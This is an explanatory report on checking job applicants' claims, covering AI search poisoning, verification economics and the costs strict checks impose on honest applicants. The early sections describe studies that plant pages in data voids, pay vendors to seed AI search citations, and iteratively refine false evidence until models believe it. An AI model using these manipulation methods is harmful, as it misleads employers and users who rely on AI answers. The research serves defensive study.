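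A "data void" is a topic with little reliable coverage. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) planted one page for each of 56 such topics, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page or its content appeared in 31% of answers. This rose to 42.3% when the page was on an established site, or on a new one they had submitted to search engines. Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited the content included a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly.

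The questions in this study contained the terms that the planted pages covered. A screener who searches for an applicant's name or an obscure former employer is also using terms that planted pages could cover, so the result is probably relevant to hiring.

Where a page appears strongly affects whether AI search tools cite it. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, invented a concept and published posts about it on sites that these tools often cite. Eight of ten tools cited the posts within a week. In tests with other topics, the tools hadn't cited a self-hosted WordPress site after a week, even with 40 posts. Germain's success with a personal site doesn't necessarily contradict this, since search engines may already have indexed his site.

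An applicant can also pay a vendor to post false claims online. Liu and colleagues paid one $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The vendor published 13 posts across five platforms, and an AI search tool cited one of them within an hour. This was a single purchase, so it shows that the service can work but not how often it does.

Popularity counts can be bought too. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, users can "star" projects they like. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched records from July 2019 to December 2024 for suspicious patterns, such as the same group of accounts starring the same projects within a month, and found about 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects with signs of a fake-star campaign. In July 2024, the peak month, 16.7% of projects that received at least 50 stars had such signs.

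Most of these projects seem to have promoted malware rather than a programmer's career, although earlier research identified résumé fraud as one motive for buying stars. A fake star doesn't prove that the project's owner bought it, because fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal. He et al. found that these accounts rarely reported problems, proposed code changes or wrote comments, all of which are harder to fake than stars. Code changes that other people's projects have accepted are therefore better evidence than stars, although AI coding tools have probably made them easier to produce since 2024.

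LLMs may not make this distinction themselves. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Ashkinaze et al.) found that models could barely tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

An organisation can reduce the risk by choosing its permitted sources before it searches. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) does this with Japanese web domains that the registry issues only to verified organisations, such as universities and companies. This restriction excludes anonymous pages, but a verified company can still publish something false. It also excludes genuine evidence on personal sites, so the screener should use the list to decide what counts as confirmation, not to reject applicants whom the listed sites don't mention.

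### Labels and persuasive evidence

Telling a model that a source is trustworthy creates another risk, because models defer to the label. In Kumar's experiments, models tended to accept the same wrong answer more often when the label's wording was more authoritative. The source label also influenced most models more than a user's claim to be an expert did.

Kumar then altered the models' internal activity to see whether the two effects were separate. In three open models, removing the pattern linked to sources cut agreement with a wrong source by about 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the pattern linked to users cut it by at most 11. A screener that has learned not to accept applicants' claims may therefore still accept claims on a page that an applicant planted, and an employer should test for both weaknesses.

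A label that describes the check, such as "the registrar confirmed this degree on 3 March", is safer than one that calls the source "verified". For web pages, *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) tells its model to use trust labels to set its confidence and decide whether to search further, but not to decide whether a claim is true.

Evidence can also persuade a model without any label. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims, ranging from obvious falsehoods to subtle distortions. One copy of the model, the "planner", drafted evidence for each claim. A "reviewer" looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and a "refiner" rewrote the evidence to remove them while keeping the false message. The reviewing and refining could repeat several times.

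The researchers then asked models how much they believed each claim, from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). They also tested a defence in which an "analyst" model reads the evidence first and adds a warning about the likely intent behind it. The table gives average scores for the subtle distortions.

| Model | No evidence | First draft | After three rounds of refinement | With a warning by GPT-4.1 | With a warning by Qwen2.5-72B |
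|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.45 |

The first drafts of the evidence barely raised belief and sometimes made models more suspicious, but the refined versions moved every model from doubt to belief. Qwen-turbo was more gullible with reasoning than without it, when its score was 3.36. The paper's headline figure is an average rise of 93.0% in belief scores, which sounds larger than it is because the models started from low scores. On the obvious falsehoods, GPT-5's score rose by 140%, from 1.19 to 2.86, but was still below the midpoint.

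The warnings helped, but no model returned to its original level of doubt. GPT-4.1, which had also written the false evidence, wrote the most effective warnings, lowering scores by 31.8% on average. Qwen2.5-72B's warnings lowered scores by only 11.0%. Models newer than GPT-5 may resist such evidence better.

This defence is hard to apply to job applications. It relies on the analyst detecting that evidence is meant to support a particular claim, which GPT-5 did for about 99% of the fabricated evidence. But an honest reference is also meant to support the applicant. Unless tests show that the warnings only slightly reduce belief in true claims, an employer should use them only to decide which sources to contact.

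### Which source to try first

For a fact that an institution records, such as a degree or employment dates, a reasonable order is:

1. a lookup in the issuer's own records, or in a database that the issuer supplies
2. a signed credential from an issuer the organisation already recognises
3. a direct reply from the issuer, using contact details found independently
4. a referee whose identity and job the organisation has confirmed
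5. a page on a site whose owner checks what it publishes
6. pages that anyone can post, and counts of stars, followers or citations.

A signed credential can come first when a lookup is slow or expensive, because it provides much the same confirmation in seconds.

The order changes for claims about the quality of someone's work. A manager who reviewed an analyst's queries knows more about them than the payroll department does, and a supervised task may provide better evidence than either.

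An issuer's confirmation is weaker evidence when the issuer profits from saying yes. If an organisation sells awards, an independent newspaper's report on how it chooses winners is more useful than its own confirmation. An old web page can be valuable for a similar reason. If a web archive confirms that a list of science-fair winners was published in 2019, the list is unlikely to have been planted for a job advertised in 2026.

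An applicant's current employer may be the best source, but calling them could lead to the applicant losing their job, so payroll data or a payslip is a better choice until there is an offer. An applicant whose university closed, or who fled the country that holds their records, may have only a paper certificate and former classmates. Confirmation from two classmates whom the organisation finds independently could then be better evidence than a database that never included the university.

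## Deciding how much to check

Calling a registrar or supervising a task takes staff time, so an organisation with 1,000 applicants has to ration its checks. Checks remove false claims that applicants have already made and discourage applicants from making more. A few well-placed checks can remove existing false claims, but discouraging new ones is harder because it depends on what an applicant stands to gain or lose by lying.

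### When a lie stops paying

Consider an applicant deciding whether to make a false claim that would win a place. Let the place be worth 1 to the applicant, and measure every other cost and benefit in the same unit:

- *h* is the chance of success with an honest application.
- *c* is the cost of faking.
- *P* is the penalty for a lie that a check exposes, on top of losing the place.
- *q* is the checking rate, the share of claims that the organisation checks.
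- *d* is the detection rate, the share of false claims that a check exposes.

An honest application is worth *h*. A false one wins the place unless a check exposes it, which happens with probability *qd*. In that case the applicant pays *P* and gets nothing. Faking costs *c* either way, so the false application is worth

(1 − *qd*) − *qd* × *P* − *c*.

Lying doesn't pay if this is no more than *h*. Rearranging gives the deterrence condition:

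*qd* ≥ (1 − *h* − *c*) ÷ (1 + *P*)

The table applies it to an applicant with an honest chance of 10%.

| Faking cost *c* | Penalty *P* | *qd* must reach | Checking rate needed if *d* = 0.9 | Checking rate needed if *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 100% | Impossible |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 67% | Impossible |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 44% | 80% |
| 0 | 2 | 0.3 | 33% | 60% |

Some entries are impossible because *qd* can't exceed *d*, since *q* is at most 1. If a check exposes only half of false claims, no amount of checking brings *qd* to 0.6. The loan reviewers named a real problem in about 11% of forged files. At that detection rate, checking would deter this applicant only if the penalty were about 7.5 times the value of the place.

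The second and third rows show that an organisation needs to check more claims when faking costs less. With a detection rate of 0.9, an organisation that receives 60 claims needs to check about 27 of them if faking costs 0.3, and 40 if AI makes faking free.

Withdrawing an offer doesn't count towards *P*, because the formula already includes the loss of the place. A penalty has to take away something more, such as the chance to apply again. An applicant with an 80% chance of winning honestly has little to gain from lying, so with *P* = 0.5 and free faking, *qd* needs to be only 0.13.

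### Checking only the strongest claim

When applicants compete for one place, an employer needs to check far fewer claims, because a lie by someone who won't win does no harm. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) works out the best rule for this case. It assumes that each applicant knows their own value to the employer, and that one applicant's value reveals nothing about another's. A check costs the employer something and always reveals the truth. The employer commits to a rule in advance and can't use payments to select people.

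The best rule has a default applicant and a threshold. The employer subtracts the cost of a check from each applicant's claimed value. If no one other than the default applicant is above the threshold, the employer gives the default applicant the place without checking anyone. Otherwise, the employer checks the applicant with the highest result, who may be the default applicant, and gives that person the place if the claim is true.

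Suppose applicants' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a check costs the equivalent of 8 points of value. Under Ben-Porath and colleagues' formula, the employer checks someone only if an applicant other than the default one claims more than 40. If the others claim 35 and 30, the default applicant gets the place unchecked. If one of them claims 70 and the default applicant claims 60, the employer checks the person who claimed 70. The threshold of 40 falls to 20 if a check costs 2 points and rises to 60 if it costs 18. If a check costs 50 points or more, it is never worthwhile.

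No one gains by lying under this rule. The other applicants can win only if the employer checks their claims. The default applicant's claim matters only when someone else has passed the threshold, and then the default applicant, too, can win only if the employer checks it.

Choosing a default applicant might make sense for an internal promotion but would be hard to defend in an open competition. If the employer values an empty place highly enough, the default is to leave it empty. The employer then checks the top claimant only if that person would be worth more than an empty place after subtracting the cost of the check.

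Ben-Porath and colleagues also consider a fine for lying. If the fine is worth half as much as the place, the employer needs to check the top claim only two-thirds of the time. Their equation for the checking rate is the same as the deterrence condition above if faking is free, detection is perfect and the claim would otherwise be certain to win.

Under the rule, the employer is more likely to choose an applicant as the default if that person is more expensive to check. This gives applicants a reason to make their claims hard to verify, so a screener should not accept a claim merely because checking it would be expensive.

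### Lies that come to light after the award

Employers often find out what a new hire can do only after months of work. By then the person has drawn a salary, so dismissal takes back only part of what the job was worth to them. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study this problem with one job and several applicants who look equally good to the employer beforehand. After hiring one, the employer learns that person's true value at no cost and can then take away a fixed share of what the job is worth to them.

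Suppose that share is 75%. If the employer picks the highest claim, a weak applicant who tells the truth has almost no chance of winning, while one who lies and wins keeps 25% of the prize. Everyone therefore claims the maximum, and the employer is in effect choosing at random.

To keep weak applicants honest, the employer has to give them at least 25% of the best applicants' chance of being picked. With enough applicants, the best rule is a lottery in which everyone who claims to be above a single bar gets four tickets and everyone else gets one. An employer can run the same lottery by shortlisting everyone who claims to be above the bar and a random share of the rest, then drawing a name from the shortlist.

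If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the employer can take back a share *L* of the prize, the best bar is

100 ÷ (1 + √(1 − *L*)).

With *L* = 0.75, the bar is about 67. The third of applicants above it hold two-thirds of the tickets, and the winner's average value is also about 67, compared with 50 for a purely random choice.

In this example, the rule works no better with 1,000 applicants than with three, because the weakest applicants must always have a quarter of the strongest applicants' chance of being picked. An employer that relies on dismissing bad hires would therefore gain nothing from attracting a larger pool of similar people. When there are fewer applicants than the lottery needs, the best rule limits how high or low a claim can count, then picks the applicant with the highest claim and breaks ties at random.

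The lottery makes up for a weak penalty, so checking before the award is usually better if the employer can afford it. If that check is perfect, the employer can give the place to the strongest claimant without rewarding liars.

### Fewer checks than places

A funder may have 300 grants to award and a team that can check only 100 applications. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) finds the best rule when checks are perfect and their number is fixed and smaller than the number of places.

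In their example, three applicants compete for two places and the employer can make one check. The applicants' values are again spread evenly, this time from 0 to 100. Giving the places to the two highest claimants encourages applicants to lie, because one winner always goes unchecked. The employer could more safely check the top claimant and draw lots for the other place, but would then ignore what the other two claims could reveal.

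The best rule uses two cut-offs, at about 35 and 45. An applicant who claims more than 45 gets a place if they rank in the top two. An applicant who claims between 35 and 45 gets a place on merit only if they rank first. The employer checks one of these winners at random, with higher claims more likely to be checked. Any remaining places are filled by lottery.

| Rule | Average combined value of the two winners |
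|---|---|
| Random choice | 100 |
| Check the top claimant, draw lots for the other place | 112.5 |
| Best rule with one check | 122.3 |
| Full knowledge of everyone's value | 125 |

A single check therefore recovers nearly 90% of the difference between random choice and full knowledge. Someone who claims 100 is always in line for a place but is checked about 65% of the time, so a liar succeeds about 35% of the time. The lottery gives an honest applicant with a value below 35 the same chance, so such an applicant gains nothing by lying.

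This works only while applicants don't know how strong their rivals are. If a weak applicant learned that two others had claimed very high values, they would know that no place was left for the lottery and that they could win only by lying. An organisation using such a rule shouldn't publish a running count of strong applications.

### Checks and applicants that can be wrong

Applicants often have only a rough idea of how good they would be at a job. Khalfan (2023), in *Optimal Allocation with Noisy Inspection*, models such an applicant and an employer who can pay for an inspection that reveals the truth. The best rule that treats applicants differently based on what they report inspects everyone who reports good prospects and accepts those who do well enough. It also accepts a small share of those who report poor prospects, without inspecting any of them.

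Suppose 10% of people with poor prospects would pass the inspection because they are better than they think. The employer must then accept, without inspection, at least 10% of those who admit to poor prospects, or they would all claim good ones. If it raises the pass mark so that only 5% of people with poor prospects would pass, it needs to accept only 5% without inspection. The higher mark also rejects some people whom the inspection has shown to be worth hiring, but Khalfan shows that the best rule includes such rejections. If separating the two groups is too expensive, the employer does better to inspect everyone or no one.

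Khalfan assumes that inspections never make mistakes, but real document checks miss forgeries. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that their rule remains close to the best when checks are almost perfect. When checks are worthless, the employer should pick the applicant who looks best on average. They do not solve the cases in between, where most real checks fall.

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk account for missed lies by reducing the expected penalty. If the employer can take back 80% of the prize but discovers only half of the lies, a liar expects to lose 40% of the prize. In the example above, the bar and the winner's average value would both fall from 67 to about 56. The deterrence condition accounts for missed lies in the same way, by multiplying *q* by *d*, and is probably the more practical guide for an employer whose checks miss some lies.

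### Softening the cut-off

Some scores are hard to check at all, such as a test result that coaching has inflated. An organisation can still remove the reason to inflate them. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, look for the best rule under which nobody gains by faking. The rule gives each score a chance of winning a place, and it has to satisfy one condition for every pair of scores:

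chance at the higher score − chance at the lower score ≤ cost of faking the difference

A sharp cut-off breaks this condition, because an applicant one point below it can gain a place by faking one point. The chance of a place has to rise gradually with the score instead.

In the earlier strategic classification example, people with an honest score of at least 70 deserve a place, and a place is worth the effort of faking 15 points. We also assume here that each point takes the same effort to fake, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, places are unlimited, and an applicant's value to the organisation is their honest score minus 70. The best honest rule raises the chance of a place steadily from 0 at a score of 62.5 to 100% at 77.5. An applicant at 66 has a 23% chance. They would gain nothing by faking a score of 77.5, because adding 77 percentage points to their chance would take effort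 equal to 77% of the place's value.

A quarter of the people on the slope get the wrong decision. They are all close to the bar, where mistakes matter least, so the organisation loses only about 2% of the value it could get from perfect decisions. The earlier remedy, a bar at 85, would lose none of that value, but applicants as a group are a third better off with the slope once the effort of faking is subtracted.

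The loss grows quickly as faking gets cheaper.

| A place is worth faking | Scores on the slope | Value lost compared with perfect decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 62.5 to 77.5 | 2% |
| 30 points | 55 to 85 | 8% |
| 60 points | 40 to 100 | 33% |

Perez-Richet and Skreta find even larger benefits for applicants when each extra point is easier to fake than the last. The best honest rule is then S-shaped, rising fastest around the score at which people start to deserve a place. The researchers compare this rule with the one that gives the organisation the most value when faking is allowed. They give two illustrations, each taken at the point most favourable to the honest rule. In one, the honest rule lowers the organisation's value by 6.25% and raises applicants' total benefit by 144%. In the other, the figures are 4.4% and 209%. These percentages depend on the researchers' chosen assumptions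 about how hard it is to fake each point, so they show what is possible rather than what a typical employer should expect.

The method fails if small exaggerations take no effort. For example, if the effort of faking rises with the square of the distance from the truth, a small exaggeration takes almost no effort, and the only rule under which no applicant gains by exaggerating is one that gives everyone the same chance. Improving wording with an LLM is close to this case because it takes seconds. A softened cut-off therefore suits a supervised test, where a higher score takes real effort, better than a cover letter.

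With limited places, the organisation can keep the slope but move it up until the expected number of winners matches the number of places. It doesn't always need a lottery. For example, a funder could give applicants on the slope part of the money they asked for.

### A test that tolerates some faking

The same two economists showed earlier, in *Test Design under Falsification* (Skreta and Perez-Richet, 2021), that the most accurate test may be one that some people cheat on. Their example has three kinds of applicant. Half are unsuitable and worth −3 each to the employer, a quarter are moderately suitable and worth 1, and a quarter are very suitable and worth 3. An applicant who pretends to be another kind loses one-fifth of the difference between the two kinds' values, and one who gets a place gains 1.

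If the employer passes everyone who appears at least moderately suitable, unsuitable applicants fake moderate suitability and get in, because they lose 0.8 by faking and gain a place worth 1. If it passes only those who appear very suitable, unsuitable applicants would lose 1.2 by faking, so they don't try. Moderately suitable applicants lose only 0.4 by faking high suitability, so they do it and pass. The employer then accepts exactly the right people, although half of them have cheated.

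The employer could accept every very suitable applicant, 80% of the moderately suitable ones and none of the unsuitable ones. Under this honest rule, nobody gains by faking. The employer loses 5% of the value, and applicants' total benefit, after subtracting the burden of faking, rises by 12.5%.

An employer that cares only about accuracy would choose the test that people cheat on, but there are good reasons to give up the 5%. Under that test, moderately suitable applicants who refuse to cheat lose their places, and a scandal can do wider damage. Perez-Richet and Skreta cite the manipulation of liver waiting lists in Germany, after which organ donation fell by 20–40%.

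There is no such trade-off for a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone has a degree. Skreta and Perez-Richet prove that with only two kinds of applicant, an honest test can be just as useful to the employer as one that people cheat on. But even the honest test may not be very useful. Suppose the employer would rather hire nobody than choose at random, and faking a degree costs an applicant 30% of what the job is worth to them. If the employer can't check, the best it can do is accept 30% of those who claim the degree, because a higher rate would make faking worthwhile. If faking is free and the employer can't observe it, the test gives the employer no useful information.

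### Choices for 20 jobs and 1,000 applicants

In the running example, 200 of the 1,000 applicants falsely claim a required skill but otherwise look as strong as the rest. Suppose a check exposes 90% of false claims and never flags a true one. In that case, where the employer makes its checks matters much more than how many it makes.

| Whom the employer checks | Number of checks | Unskilled people among the 20 hires |
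|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 4 |
| A random sample of all applicants | 60 | 3.8 |
| The 60 finalists | 60 | 0.5 |
| Each person about to get an offer, and replacements for those who fail | About 24 | 0.5 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0.5 |

Checking only the people about to get an offer follows the same logic as Ben-Porath and colleagues' rule. But if checks take weeks, checking all 60 finalists at once may be worth the extra cost, because the employer doesn't have to start another check whenever someone fails.

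Even so, these checks might not discourage false claims. An applicant who lacks a required skill has no chance of reaching the offer stage honestly, so *h* is 0. A false claim gives that applicant a 2% chance without the checks and a 0.2% chance with them. If faking is free and there is no penalty, the lie is still worth trying, and the employer may face 200 false claims again next year.

The deterrence condition needs a small change here, because most false claims fail without any check. If *w* is the chance that a lie would win without checks, and the employer checks only would-be winners, the condition becomes

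*qd* ≥ (1 − (*h* + *c*) ÷ *w*) ÷ (1 + *P*).

Checking every would-be winner makes *qd* 0.9, so a penalty worth about 11% of the job is enough to deter the lie. A faking cost of just 0.2% of the job's value is also enough, because the applicant incurs it every time but rarely wins. Small costs matter much more when the chance of winning is low, which is one reason free AI tools can lead to so many speculative applications.

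A larger penalty lets the employer deter the lie with fewer checks. If *P* is 1, it could check only 56% of the applicants in line for an offer. But with only about 24 checks to make, the saving is small, and an applicant who lies anyway is more likely to be hired. The employer should check the required skill for every offer and penalize only lies it has confirmed.

Random checks are more useful for minor claims. Suppose a finalist has a one-in-three chance of getting the job, and a small exaggeration would add 5 percentage points. If the employer rejects anyone it catches, a finalist who exaggerates risks losing that one-in-three chance in order to gain 5 points. Even with no other penalty, *qd* needs to be only 0.13 to deter the exaggeration, so checking about one in seven such claims is enough.

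The employer can also reduce the benefit of getting just over the cut-off. A finalist has about a one-in-three chance of a job, since 20 of the 60 get one. With a sharp cut-off, someone ranked 61st can gain that chance by rising one place. The employer could instead take the top 40 and draw the other 20 finalists by lot from those ranked 41st to 80th. Moving from 61st to 60th then gains nothing, and moving up into the lottery, or out of it into the top 40, gains half as much as crossing the old cut-off. The drawback is that some people ranked 41st to 60th lose their places to people ranked lower. This is a reasonable trade if the ranking can't reliably separate the two groups. The lottery does little about the missing skill, which the employer still has to check.

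### What the models leave out

The deterrence condition depends on the odds applicants believe they face, not the true odds. With *h* = 0.1, *P* = 0.5 and free faking, a true *qd* of 0.6 should be enough. But an applicant who thinks it is 0.3 expects a lie to be worth 0.55, and will probably tell it. Announcing the checks, as Caltech does, can help if applicants believe the announcement. People who sincerely think they have a skill they lack won't be deterred, because they don't know they are taking a risk.

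Penalties also affect people differently. A ban on future applications could be serious for someone in a small profession, but it has little effect on a person using a stolen identity, who can apply again under another name. For that person *P* is close to 0, so only detection protects the employer.

The cost of faking is also hard to estimate, because an applicant can send the same forged certificate to many employers, while the models cover only one competition at a time. If a forgery costs 0.3 of the value of a place and supports 100 applications, it costs only 0.003 per application. An employer that assumes the full cost for each application will check too little. A softened cut-off has a similar weakness, since a slope that keeps most applicants honest is too steep to deter someone who can fake for less than the designer assumed.

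The models also assume that the organisation will stick to its rule. If checks deter every lie, they find nothing, and a manager looking for savings has an obvious reason to cut them. Once applicants notice the cut, lying becomes worthwhile again. An organisation should therefore not judge its checks only by the number of false claims they catch.

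## Protecting honest applicants from strict checks

Honest applicants can fail a check because the university that awarded their degree has closed, a foreign registrar doesn't answer emails, or they work two jobs and have no time to track down a certificate. Others send everything but are rejected because software wrongly flags a genuine document as forged. Stricter checks produce more of these false rejections, which affect some groups of applicants more than others.

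Suppose 800 applicants truthfully claim a required degree, and 80 of them studied abroad or at a university that has since closed. The employer insists on confirmation from the university, which 95% of the other 720 can get but only half of the 80 can. The employer therefore rejects 36 of the 720 and 40 of the 80. The overall failure rate among truthful applicants is 9.5%, which looks tolerable even though half of the smaller group failed. The employer will notice this only if it counts failures separately for people with foreign, old or informal records.

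### Failing to prove a claim and being accused of lying

When asked for proof, honest applicants have to spend time, sometimes pay a fee, and may lose the place they applied for. If they are accused of fraud, they can also lose their reputation, their current payments or the right to apply again. Concluding that an applicant lied therefore requires much more evidence than concluding that a claim couldn't be confirmed.

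Let *p* be the probability that an applicant lied, given everything the organisation knows. Let *G* be the benefit of accusing a liar and *H* the harm of accusing an honest person. An accusation does more good than harm only if *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means

*p* > *H* ÷ (*G* + *H*).

If a wrongful accusation does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the probability *p* that an accusation is correct has to exceed 90% to justify making it. When forgery is rare, half or more of the documents a detector flags can be genuine, so *p* is often far below 90% after a flag. Such a flag justifies asking the applicant about the document, but not accusing them of forgery.

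In 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, used Home Office travel data to look for people who had moved abroad but were still claiming child benefit, which is for families living in the UK. The UK National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and immediately stopped the payments, before asking the families to prove where they lived. Of the families investigated, 38% were ineligible. Another 59%, or about 14,000, either proved eligible or had UK employment records that cleared them.

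The travel data had known gaps. They recorded planned trips, so someone who cancelled one could seem to have left. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland seemed never to have returned. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched HMRC's payroll records for signs of a UK job, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone received a letter. HMRC then staffed the rollout with temporary workers, judged this check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. Claimants who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

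HMRC still estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs, so the flag did find real overpayments. But even in the pilot, 46% of the people matched were eligible or had payroll records that cleared them. HMRC (2026) has accepted that it made errors and says it will follow all the auditors' recommendations.

California's unemployment agency made a similar mistake on a larger scale during the pandemic. It bought fraud scores from an outside company and used them to suspend 1.1 million claims without warning. At least 600,000 of the claims were real, according to the state Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2022-23 Budget*.

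### Why a well-run programme still turns away people it wants to help

The best measurements of the effects of strict checks come from benefit programmes. *Transfer Program Complexity and the Take-Up of Social Benefits* (Kleven and Kopczuk, 2011) distinguishes three errors: eligible people may not apply, eligible people may apply and be turned down, and ineligible people may receive the benefit. An agency can easily overlook the eligible people who never apply, because its files have no record of them.

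In the model, an agency with a fixed budget wants to pay a minimum benefit to as many poor people as it can. It can't see a person's true earning ability *a*, only a measurement:

measured ability = *a* + *ε* ÷ *α*

Here *ε* is a random error, which tends to be larger for people whose circumstances are hard to document, and *α* is the rigour of the test. The agency pays anyone who measures below a cut-off. More rigour shrinks the error but makes applying more expensive. If *f*(*α*) is the cost of applying and *B* is the benefit, a person who doesn't mind risk applies only when

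chance of acceptance > *f*(*α*) ÷ *B*.

Suppose a more rigorous test raises an eligible woman's chance of acceptance from 66% to 79%, but also raises the cost of applying from 40% to 80% of the benefit. She would apply under the lax test, because her 66% chance of getting the benefit outweighs a cost of 40% of it. She would not apply under the rigorous test, even though it would judge her more accurately, because a 79% chance doesn't quite cover a cost of 80%.

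The agency can spend all its money on eligible people if its budget is small enough, and can pay everybody if its budget is very large. Kleven and Kopczuk prove that between these extremes, the best programme makes all three errors. The agency could discourage every ineligible person from applying, but only with rules that also shut out many eligible people. If it then loosens the cut-off slightly, it reaches more eligible people and lets in almost no one else.

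In simulations for the 2008 version of their paper, Kleven and Kopczuk found that applying to the best programme used up 35–65% of the benefit's value. The agency in the model accepts this because it counts how many poor people it pays and ignores the burden on them. The result explains why organisations demand so much paperwork, but doesn't show that they should. An employer has the same incentive because it doesn't pay for applicants' time.

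### Who stops applying when applying gets harder

In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) used the closing of 118 US Social Security field offices from 2000 onwards to study people who never apply for disability benefits. The offices helped people file claims but didn't make the medical decisions, so a closing made applying harder without changing the standard for approval. The agency didn't choose the offices at random, but the timing of the closings appeared unrelated to local trends. Deshpande and Li therefore compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later.

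Applications fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. If the extra effort had mainly put off people with weak cases, awards would have fallen by a smaller percentage than applications. The average postal area had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards each quarter, so roughly four in five of the missing applications would have succeeded. That estimate assumes losing the office's help didn't make the remaining applications less successful.

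| Type of claim | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Never approved | 4.8% |
| Rejected at first, approved on appeal | 34% |
| Approved at once, recovery possible or expected | 17% |
| Approved at once, no recovery expected | 3.3% |

Applications fell most among people with valid claims that examiners tend to reject the first time. They also fell more among people who hadn't finished high school (14%) than among college graduates (5%).

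The added effort was modest. Waiting times at the office rose by about 5 minutes, processing times by 3.4 days and the drive by 10 minutes. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to crowding at the remaining offices, 4% to the longer drive, and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices.

They estimate that the closings cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved, but this estimate depends on who deserves the benefit. If only the most severely disabled people do, the closings did slightly more good than harm, because most of those people kept applying.

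However, the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that hassle can help aid reach the people who need it most, because people who can earn more give up more income by queuing. Deshpande and Li cite two experiments that support this. Requiring Indonesian households to apply for a welfare programme in person mostly screened out richer ones. When researchers helped eligible Americans enrol for food assistance, the people who joined were healthier and qualified for smaller payments than typical enrollees.

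Differences in the kind of effort applying takes probably explain much of the disagreement. In their appendix, Deshpande and Li show that the 1982 argument reverses if applying takes mental effort instead of time. People with well-paid jobs lose the most earnings by waiting in a queue, but a 14-page form is hardest for people who struggle with forms.

### How far this carries over to jobs and university places

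The small extra trouble caused by the office closings deterred one in ten disability applicants, even though an award can be worth years of income. A single job application is worth far less. By Kleven and Kopczuk's condition, an honest applicant with a 1 in 50 chance of getting the job won't apply if the burden of providing proof exceeds 2% of what the job is worth to them. Asking everyone for documents at the start could therefore deter a larger share of honest applicants than the office closings did.

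Being wrongly turned away matters less to a job applicant than to someone applying for Social Security, though, because the job applicant can try other employers. Losing an honest applicant also matters less to an employer with 800 suitable applicants for 20 jobs. Universities and public funders have more reason to worry about such losses, since many want to reach people with little experience of applying.

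Predicting who would leave is harder. Unlike benefit programmes, which look for need, employers look for skill, and skilled people may find paperwork easier or have less patience for it. The closest hiring evidence comes from AI interviews, where strong applicants dropped out at about the same rate as everyone else. The benefit studies are a good reason to measure dropout, but employers shouldn't assume the same percentages apply to hiring.

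### The case for strict checks

Effort can reveal motivation, which matters more for a job than for a disability benefit. Someone who gathers the requested documents probably wants the job, while someone who sent 300 AI-written applications last week may not reply to the request. But a parent with two jobs has more trouble finding an evening for paperwork than a student on holiday, so the employer is partly measuring free time.

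Honest applicants also have a strong interest in checks that work, because each place that goes to a liar is one they can't have. In the running example, checking the 60 finalists shifts about 3.5 of the 20 jobs from liars to honest applicants.

Whether this is worthwhile for honest applicants depends on how many people have to supply proof. If supplying it takes two hours and the employer asks all 1,000 applicants, the 800 honest ones spend 1,600 hours, or about 460 for each job they regain. If the employer asks only the finalists, 48 of whom are honest, they spend 96 hours, or about 27 per job. Honest applicants as a group should welcome the finalist check, but those who can't prove a true claim lose under either arrangement, and the jobs go to people with better documentation.

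### Safeguards and their price

**Alternative proof** helps truthful applicants who can't get the one document an employer requires. Of the 1,000 people who claim a degree, 800 are truthful, and 724 of those can get the university's confirmation. Suppose 10 of the 200 untruthful applicants (5%) also pass the check. The employer then offers another route to the 266 who fail, such as a call with a former lecturer whom the employer finds independently. If 60% of the truthful people and 5% of the untruthful ones pass this way, that adds 46 truthful applicants and 9 or 10 untruthful ones. With 20 jobs to fill from those who pass, the expected number of hires without the degree rises from about 0.3 to 0.5.

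That seems a fair tradeoff, but it depends on the second route being hard to fake. If 40% of the untruthful applicants can fake it, the number rises to about 2.

**Staged requests** reduce the work on both sides. If the employer asks only the 60 finalists for proof, it should need about 16 alternative checks instead of 266. But applicants then learn late what they have to find. HMRC now gives families a month to respond before it stops any payment. An employer can rarely wait that long after its final interview, so it could ask for documents when it invites applicants to that interview.

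Before asking applicants for information, an organisation should check its own records. In 2022 the California analyst Chas Alamo criticised the state's unemployment agency for demanding information already in its databases (NSPR, 2022). HMRC's payroll check shows that searching existing records can require experienced staff.

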